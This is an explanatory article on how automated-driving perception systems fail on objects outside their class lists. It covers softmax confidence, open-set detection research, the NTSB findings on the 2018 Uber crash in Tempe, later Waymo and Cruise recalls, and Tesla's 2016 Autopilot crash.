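# How perception systems fail on objects outside their list of classes

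## What is a closed class list, and what happens to an object outside it?

A perception system is the part of a robot or automated vehicle that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, that description is largely an inventory of objects, such as a vehicle forty metres ahead or a pedestrian on the kerb. Engineers usually decide beforehand which types of object the system can report. This fixed set is the class list, also called a taxonomy or an ontology. Roads also contain objects that these lists leave out, such as a mattress fallen from a roof rack. An object that fits no specific class on the list is called an out-of-ontology object, even if the system can put it in a catch-all class such as "other" or "unknown".

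Any machine that sorts objects into a fixed list of classes can fail on an object outside that list. Automated driving is the best place to study these failures because crash reports and recall filings are public.

### From sensor to steering

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's software, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives a detailed public account of how the perception system was meant to work, from start to finish.

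The Uber car carried eight radars, ten cameras and a roof-mounted lidar. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. From the combined data, the software picked out objects (detection), followed each one over time to get its heading and speed (tracking), and gave it a type (classification). A track is the record that links the detections of one object over time.

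The Uber software next predicted the object's path. It assigned the object a goal based on its class and position, then used the goal and the track to generate several possible trajectories. A vehicle in a travel lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planning software adjusted the car's motion or began an emergency manoeuvre. The predicted path therefore depends heavily on the object's class, so a mistake in the class also affects braking and steering.

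Some developers no longer build these steps separately. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are each developing a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, has moved partly towards this approach. It once used many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for a few large models instead. The software still produces explicit objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes, a second predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories for the car, and a separate layer checks those trajectories.

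The information such a system records about each object has also changed. Programmers used to choose it by hand, listing the type of vehicle, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's network now learns its own description of each object, which can contain far more than a class label. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained the change in Understanding AI's newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that nobody can write down a set of variables that is sufficient for driving well. Because the system still represents objects explicitly, engineers can check whether it found everything it was supposed to find. But someone has to decide what it was supposed to find, so the tests still require some kind of list.

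### What a closed-set classifier computes

A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of its listed classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, define the closed-set setting as one where the test labels come from the same classes as the training labels, and the model returns a probability for each class. In open-set recognition, test images may also come from classes absent from training, so the model must return an additional score for whether the input belongs to any known class.

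The probabilities usually come from a function named softmax. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the raw score of class $y$ for the input $x$, and the sum runs over every class on the list. Suppose that the list is vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and that two objects produce these scores:

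| Class | Object A: score | Object A: softmax | Object B: score | Object B: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8 | 0.84 | −4 | 0.84 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 0.11 | −6 | 0.11 |
| Cyclist | 5 | 0.04 | −7 | 0.04 |

Object A might be a van in plain view, and object B a heap of scaffolding poles that looks like nothing on the list. Their outputs are identical because each of B's scores is 12 lower than A's, which divides every exponential in the numerator and denominator by $e^{12}$, and the factor cancels. Before the division, the exponentials add up to about 3,533 for A and about 0.022 for B, but the output doesn't show this difference. The 0.84 is the probability that the object is a vehicle, assuming it is one of the three classes. A planner that treats it as "84% sure this is a vehicle" leaves out that assumption.

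Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real pair of inputs that behaves much like this. Their network sorted small photographs into ten classes, including animals and vehicles. Its top softmax value was 1.0 for a picture from one of those classes and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of them. The logarithm of the summed exponentials separated the two better, at 11.19 for the first picture and 7.11 for the second. They chose the pair as an illustration, and the raw total isn't a clean measure of evidence either, because the standard training loss depends only on the differences between scores. Still, the total holds information that softmax discards, and some methods for rejecting unknown objects use it.

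False confidence can come from close resemblance as well as weak evidence, since an unlisted object may look so much like a listed one that its raw scores are also high. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to this kind of overlap, because a model that has learned only the known classes has nothing to lower its confidence when an unfamiliar input shares their features. Their experiments did not use images, but the reasoning applies fairly readily to cameras.

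### Why a detector can overlook what a classifier would misname

A classifier names whatever it is given. A detector has the harder job of finding the objects in a scene and discarding everything else, and most candidate regions in a photograph contain nothing of interest. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors by how they discard these regions. Some early detectors had to assign every window of the image to a known class, which produced so many false detections that researchers abandoned the approach. Most two-stage detectors, which propose regions and then classify them, have an additional "background" class learned from regions that contain no labelled object. Other designs score each class independently, or first estimate whether a region holds an object at all.

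A detector learns to put unlisted objects in the background class. The people who annotate training images draw boxes only around the listed types. If a street photograph contains two cars and a rubbish skip, and "skip" is not on the list, the skip counts as background along with the tarmac. Each skip in the training images therefore trains the detector to ignore skips. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) identifies this as the reason why methods from open-set classification do not transfer easily to detection. An image classifier may never have seen the unknown class before, whereas a detector may have been trained to ignore many examples of it.

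*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) offers a fairly direct test of how much it matters that detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background. Its baseline was a standard detector trained on 20 of the 80 classes labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. On objects from the other 60 classes, the baseline reached an average recall of 10.9%. (Recall is the share of objects found, here averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how well the box must fit.) The researchers then cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto backdrops made by enlarging a small patch of the same photograph, so that the background hardly ever contained an unlabelled object. They also kept the original photographs in part of the training, so that the detector stayed accustomed to real scenes. With labels for the same 20 classes, recall on the other 60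 rose to 30.8%.

The baseline's results also varied widely by class. It found 78.6% of bears and 28.6% of elephants, but only 1.2% of doughnuts and 0.4% of carrots. The 20 training classes included cows and horses, so an unlisted object may be more likely to be detected if it looks like something on the list. If so, a detector on the road would be most likely to miss the debris that least resembles its listed classes.

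Incomplete labelling can also make detection worse for listed classes. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) points out that when annotators skip some objects of these classes, the boundary between known and unknown becomes less clear and detection gets worse.

### Missed, misnamed or filed under "other"

A detector can miss an object outside its class list, report it under a wrong class, or report it under a catch-all class that the planner then handles badly. Which of these happens depends at least as much on the software's design as on the object.

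Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, tested a detector with 20 known classes on 15,704 objects outside those classes. The plainest version of the detector placed a reasonably fitting box on 67.3% of these objects and did not locate the rest. Because it had outputs only for the known classes, it gave every object it boxed a known label. It labelled trucks as cars 66% of the time.

The researchers then added an output for "not known", which also had to cover background. This had little effect on how well the detector located unknown objects, and wrong labels fell to 0.4% of them. Yet the detector reported only about 0.5% of them as unknown. Another 61.1% had a good box and the right label but were lost because each image keeps only its 100 top-ranked detections, and patches of background outranked them. This is probably because an unknown object often resembles a known class, as a zebra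 resembles a horse, while a stretch of wall resembles none and so scores higher on "not known". Reversing the ranking recovered 37.6% of the objects.

COCO photographs are not road scenes, so the exact shares will differ in a car. But the difficulty carries over to driving. *WayPOP* (2026), a benchmark that inserts unlisted objects into recorded drives, found that current methods still struggle to locate and follow them.

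A vehicle may still detect an object that its camera detector misses. Lidar pulses bounce off a mattress as they do off a car, so the mattress's shape is in the data. The vehicle can respond to it if some part of the software acts on unclassified shapes. Otherwise, the planner treats the space as empty.

When a system assigns an object the wrong class, the harm depends on how differently the object moves from members of that class. A truck classified as a car will mostly keep to its lane, as a car would. If the system classifies a loose horse as a vehicle, it predicts a path along the lane, but the horse may walk across it. The planner also can't rely on a low confidence value to warn it of the mistake. In the example that gives their paper its title, Dhamija and colleagues gave an image of an elephant to a detector with 20 classes, none of which was elephant, and it labeled the animal "cow"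 with a confidence of 0.96.

A detector can correctly label an unfamiliar object "other", but that label gives the path predictor no information about how the object is likely to move. Zhang and colleagues note that even the broad category "animal" would help a vehicle predict that an unfamiliar zebra may walk off while a fallen tree will not. According to the NTSB, Uber's software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated its current position as permanent. It counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. This works well enough for a crate at the roadside, but the software would not count an object moving into the road as a possible obstacle until it was already in the car's path.

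### New objects, new conditions and the edge of the operating domain

A perception system can fail as completely on a pedestrian in a downpour as on a mattress, but only the pedestrian is on its class list. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), defines the two cases separately. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation of labels to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a model that learned dogs from pictures taken on grass receives a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under semantic shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, as when a classifier with only the classes "dog" and "cat" receives a picture of a fox.

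The names of the research fields loosely follow this division. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging any input unlike the training data, whether the object or the conditions are new. Open-set recognition, as Vaze and colleagues use the term, concerns only new classes. The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. More rainy footage of pedestrians helps a system recognise pedestrians in rain, and a new class can help it recognise mattresses, but neither fix solves the other problem. An OOD alarm alone does not show which fix is needed, and on a wet night the system may need both.

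A system also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer designed it to work. Uber's tests in Tempe covered urban and rural roads but no highways, speeds up to 45 mph, any lighting, and most weather short of heavy rain and snow. A mattress on a dry Tempe street at noon is outside the class list even though the conditions are within the ODD. Heavy snow is outside the ODD even if the only object on the road is a pedestrian, which is on the list. Software can check some ODD limits. Uber's would not engage away from the routes the company had mapped, but the human operator had to judge the weather. A closed-set classifier cannot check whether an object is outside its class list, because every output it can give is a class on that list.

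## What did investigators find in the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe in 2018?

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo sport utility vehicle driven by Uber's software was approaching in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Neither the software nor the employee braked for Herzberg, and the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

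The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It assigned her to the wrong class part of the time and to the catch-all class "other" the rest of the time, and the data show how each label affected the predicted path. Such detail is rare, as the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list dated April 2026, includes only one other completed investigation of a developmental automated driving system, a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

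### The last 5.6 seconds

The investigators compiled a timeline from the car's recorded data and a playback of what its sensors had picked up, both provided by Uber. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The "left lane" in the table is the through lane next to the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
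| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
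| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB's documents differ on how the system first classified Herzberg. The text of the Vehicle Automation Report gives "other", but its table lists "vehicle", from radar, followed 0.4 seconds later by "other", from lidar. The final report gives "vehicle" first in both its text and its table, so that is almost certainly right. The "other" in the Vehicle Automation Report's text may refer to the first lidar detection. The *Preliminary Report*, issued two months after the crash, gave a simpler order of unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, which some later accounts repeat. For 1.5 seconds before impact, the Vehicle Automation Report's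 table has "unknown" and the final report's has "other", but both words refer to the same catch-all class.

### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

Software needs at least two positions of an object to work out its speed and heading. Whenever an object changed class, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. When the lidar label changed from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had only one usable position, so it predicted that the "vehicle" would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to build a short new history. Over the next second the label switched back and forth, and the software discarded the history each time.

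The "other" class caused a separate problem. Lidar tracked Herzberg as "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, without a change of class. The software treated "other" objects as stationary, so it predicted that she would stay where she was and did not yet count her as a possible obstacle.

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, considers the lost tracking history the real technical error. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019), he points out that perception systems misclassify objects all the time, and that developers normally limit the harm by tracking an object's motion whether or not the system has identified it. The timeline supports him only in part. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously classed Herzberg as a bicycle, so it had a growing history of her positions. Throughout that second, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along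 the left lane, although she was walking across it. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned with the bicycle label than to the motion its sensors had measured. If so, keeping the history would not have been enough unless the software also gave it more weight. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its table, so it is not possible to determine from the public data how much each rule contributed.

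At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed to "other" again. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, and the software, which classified her as a stationary object, planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan would have steered the car in the same direction. When the label returned to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, the software again had no history to use, but it could assign a goal. It placed the bicycle in the car's lane, fully in the car's path, and detected an emergency.

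A much simpler prediction, using Herzberg's position and speed without classifying her, would have done better. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds. Based on the NTSB's road widths, she had covered roughly another 10 feet in those 1.7 seconds. At that pace, she would need about 2.4 seconds to cross the 13.6-foot left lane and would enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when she first appears partly in it on the timeline. This calculation benefits from hindsight, and a car that braked for every such projection might often brake unnecessarily, a risk that already worried Uber's engineers.

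### How long the car could still have stopped

Uber's software limited its own braking to 7 m/s², about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity. A speed of 45 mph is 20.1 m/s, and the distance needed to stop from a speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ m}$$

A car travelling at 45 mph covers 29 metres, the distance it would have needed to stop, in about 1.4 seconds. To stop short of Herzberg, the car had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds or so before impact. The software still classed her as "other" at that point, and made its last change of class, to "bicycle", about 0.2 seconds later.

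That figure assumes a level road, a constant speed until braking starts, and brakes that reach full strength immediately. But Uber's software also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². It would travel about 26 metres in that time and still be moving at 15.2 m/s, so it would need another 16.5 metres to stop.

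| Braking | Distance to stop from 45 mph | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | 29 m | 1.4 s |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 1.6 s |

The middle row describes the car as Uber had programmed it, and the last row uses the jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash. The car was in fact slowing slightly for a planned right turn, but using its recorded speeds changes the first two times by less than a tenth of a second. Under the limits in force that night, the last chance to stop came about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

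The car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact. If the software had made a correct prediction then, fairly ordinary braking would have stopped the car in that distance. The required deceleration was a steady 2.7 m/s², well under half the software's limit.

The car didn't have to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed only another 2.1 feet to clear the front of the car. At the pace estimated above, that would have taken her about 0.4 seconds.

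Volvo's simulations support the same conclusion. The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it judges a collision imminent. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. In the simulations, AEB came on 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

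### The one-second pause

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding its braking or jerk limit. When the software detected one, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it was concerned about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

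After the pause, if the car could still avoid the collision within its limits, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

For an obstacle that stayed in the lane, these rules together usually prevented hard braking. If the car needed to brake at more than 7 m/s² to stop in time when the pause began, it needed to brake even harder a second later, when it was some 20 metres closer. It could therefore brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the software had revised its prediction by the end of the pause. In most genuine emergencies, this design left the operator as the only protection.

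In Tempe the pause lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. Removing it alone would not have reduced the impact speed much, because of the jerk limit. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started to brake then, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the later limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

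The NTSB accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake for a collision the car could no longer avoid, because together they removed a layer of protection. Uber had already removed another layer by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

### Was she outside the class list?

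Uber's class list had vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, with "other" for unknown objects. Herzberg fit the pedestrian class, so strictly speaking she was not outside the list. The crash began when the system misclassified her.

Templeton thinks the software probably failed to recognise her as a pedestrian because she was walking a bicycle. This is plausible, since a person beside a bicycle has an outline that matches neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist, and the list had no class in between. But the NTSB did not establish why the classifier failed. Its timeline attributes every label to radar or lidar, and Templeton notes that the agency hardly discussed what the camera software made of her. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The published evidence therefore can't show whether a new class for people pushing bicycles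 would have helped, or whether the classifier just needed more examples of them labelled "pedestrian".

The list of goals had a clearer gap. The software predicted that a pedestrian near a crosswalk would use it, but it had no explicit goal for a pedestrian anywhere else. Many accounts misreported this gap as an inability to classify pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported in 2019 that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still reproduces a passage saying that Uber had not programmed the car to classify a jaywalker. The NTSB's own wording made the mistake easy to make, since one sentence in its final report attributes the failure to classify the victim to the missing crosswalk. Elsewhere, the report states that the software could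 identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. If it did so continually, it could also predict from their speed and direction that they would cross.

Templeton, who had made the same error in an earlier article, concludes that the missing goal played no part in the crash, because the software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian and so never reached that rule. The NTSB lists the missing goal among the reasons for the wrong prediction, along with the misclassification and the discarded history, but Templeton's reading fits the timeline better. The missing goal might have mattered if the classifier had recognised her, but only a test of that case could show how much.

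Although Herzberg belonged to a class on the software's list, the crash is also evidence of how the software handled objects outside that list. Whenever it labeled her "other", it applied the same rule it would have applied to any unknown object. A large dog crossing the same road might have been labeled "other" throughout, and the software would then have kept predicting that the dog would stay still, even without a change of class. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber trained its operators for encounters with animals as well as jaywalkers, yet the only class its software had for an animal was "other".

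However, a short class list does not make such a crash inevitable. Volvo's AEB was also designed to detect particular types of object: vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Unlike Volvo's simulations, this test did not assume ideal sensors. Neither exercise shows how Volvo's software would have handled an object outside its classes.

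### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had rewritten most of the rules relevant to the crash.

| Situation | Rule in March 2018 | Rule from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| An object changes class | Ignore its earlier positions | Use all its earlier positions |
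| A pedestrian is away from a crosswalk | No explicit goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
| The software detects an emergency | Withhold braking for one second | Brake without the pause |
| The car cannot avoid the collision | Alert the operator and slow gradually | Brake hard to reduce the impact |
| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's AEB | Off during automated driving | On during automated driving |

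Uber solved the radar conflict by moving its own radars to another frequency, and it worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but it was testing at much lower speeds than in Tempe. False alarms at 45 mph could be more frequent and more dangerous.

At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It then predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that time, which would have prevented the crash.

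This result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle unlisted objects. The software recognised Herzberg correctly, so the simulation did not test how well the improved path prediction would work for an object whose label was wrong or kept changing. The software also contained other changes, and Uber's engineers already knew the scenario in detail. A more informative test would have forced the label to stay "other" and checked whether the car still braked. The published list of changes does not include a new goal for "other" objects, though the software could now combine positions recorded under different labels.

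### The probable cause

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip, rather than a software fault. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

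The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react. The lower figure probably understates how late the operator could have braked. The NTSB put the latest moment for full braking at about 2 seconds before impact, apparently because it counted the time the car needs to come to rest instead of the distance. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it would need about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. At that speed, the car covered 21 metres in 1.1 seconds. The later braking point strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive person could probably have prevented the crash.

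The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and failing to guard adequately against people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It traced all of these failures to a poor safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have revealed phone use. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. In response to the weak oversight, the NTSB recommended that regulators review developers' safety plans.

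Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk that its system would fail to classify a pedestrian crossing there or to predict her path. Macrae, who analysed 48 reports and other documents about the crash, treats technology as only one of five sources of risk, alongside structural, organisational, epistemic and cultural ones.

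Templeton defends the NTSB's emphasis. He argues that every developer's early software has faults that would cause a crash if the person at the wheel ignored the road, so blaming those faults would amount to rejecting this way of testing altogether. That is a reasonable way to judge a test programme that relies on human supervision, but the design rules are no less important, especially for a car with no operator to compensate for a wrong prediction.

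No civil trial examined those rules either. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. In *What's my role?*, Ryan et al. (2024) regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable when a safety-critical system based on machine learning fails.

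## What have later crash investigations and recalls found?

Uber gave the NTSB enough data to reconstruct how its software had labelled Herzberg from moment to moment. Most later evidence is less detailed because it comes from recall reports that companies write themselves and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The standard form, a Part 573 report, covers the defect, its cause, a chronology and a remedy. A robotaxi company usually owns its cars, so it can often install a software update before it files the report.

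Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, entered no cause in the field provided on six recall forms they filed between April 2023 and July 2026. The recalls involved a bus, a towed pickup, a utility pole, chains and gates, floodwater and closed lanes. The defect descriptions often indicate which step went wrong, but none of the forms includes a class list or the labels the software assigned, so a reader can only guess whether a class was missing. Crashes involving driver assistance provide firmer evidence about missing classes, because investigators established which targets those systems could recognise.

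### Objects that the software mispredicted or failed to avoid

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck drove straight along the centre turn lane, while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly.

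Nothing in the filing suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup, and a class list for driving is bound to include vehicles. But the pickup was moving in an unusual way. The wheels at its trailing end were turned to one side, so it never lined up behind the tow truck. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. A vehicle normally travels roughly the way it points, but this one pointed backwards and sideways while moving forwards. A path predictor that relied on its orientation would have been wrong, though Waymo has not published the path its software predicted.

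Eight months before the Phoenix collisions, Cruise had recalled its software for a prediction error. On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus in San Francisco pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software at first perceived both sections of the bus. When the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, but the software still predicted that the front was moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it from behind.

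The software apparently could model articulated vehicles well enough to link the two sections of the bus, so a missing class can't explain this crash. Linking them caused the error, since the section in plain view was slowing down. The software would probably have braked earlier if it had treated the rear of the bus as an unidentified box and measured its speed. Uber's software in Tempe also seems to have relied more on the expected behaviour of a class than on measured motion. Each class engineers add brings assumptions about how its members move, which need testing as much as the label does. Cruise replaced the faulty code, which had been in use for ten weeks, two days after the crash. That November, it had to file another recall, this time for its collision detection software, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023).

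The software can also predict an object's motion perfectly well and still hit it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it struck a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
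2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. No other object near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. In principle, such a score lets a car respond sensibly to an object it can't name, for example by driving over a paper bag but not into a bollard. Since the perception system scored the pole, it must have detected something there, but it underestimated the danger of hitting it, so the car did not avoid it. It is unclear from the filing whether the software also misclassified the pole or had no class for poles at all.

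The fourth condition helps to explain how the fault could go unnoticed in software dating back to March 2022. If a bin stood next to a pole, the car would steer around the bin and happen to miss the pole too. After the collision, Waymo updated the software and added hard road edges to its map near poles. The map protects the car even when the score is wrong, but only from permanent objects that the mapmakers know about, not from something like a mattress that fell onto the road an hour ago.

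Waymo's collisions with chains and gates are the most likely of these cases to involve a missing class. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024, citing reports of such collisions, and identified seven between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last of which happened in December 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the 16 collisions to how the software detected or responded to the object. That wording could cover almost any fault, including a missing class.

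The two explanations would require different repairs. Few lidar pulses may hit a thin chain across a driveway, and a detector could discard the faint shape as noise. A gate is easier to detect, but the software must also recognise that it is shut and that the car cannot pass. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began to ask about it. The company reported that its November 2024 software release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but the filing doesn't give collision rates from before and after the release. Waymo decided on a recall in May 2025, four months after the whole fleet had received the new software.

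### Driver assistance with a short list of targets

Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway. The car hit the side of the truck's semitrailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

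NHTSA's *Investigation PE 16-007* (2017) explains why the automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not respond to the truck. The AEB combined a radar and a camera, and it braked only if both detected a threat. The camera's software, supplied by Mobileye, recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large set of rear-view images, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. Tesla had designed the radar to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing its path, so neither sensor identified it as a threat.

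The names on a class list can overstate what a system recognises, even for objects as common on highways as trucks. For the Tesla's camera, "vehicle" meant roughly "the back of a vehicle", so the same truck would have been a better match if the car had approached it from behind. A fair description of the list would also include the viewpoints and movements for which each class works.

Like Uber's engineers, the makers of AEB wanted to avoid false alarms, which gave them a reason to keep the list of targets narrow. False alarms are rarer in a system that requires two sensors to agree. If each sensor wrongly reported a threat in one case out of a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would do so in only one case out of a million. But such a system doesn't brake at all for an object that either sensor fails to recognize. A 2011 industry research project cited by NHTSA tested AEB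 on crossing traffic and found that no configuration responded reliably. It warned that a system sensitive enough to respond to these crashes might also brake more often when there was no threat.

None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed the automatic emergency braking in its cars through the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic, so Tesla was not unusual. On a test track, a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency closed its investigation without identifying a defect, since the system had performed as designed. Engineers can't rely on defect findings alone to learn which objects a car will hit, because failing to brake for an object the designers deliberately left out may never count as a defect.

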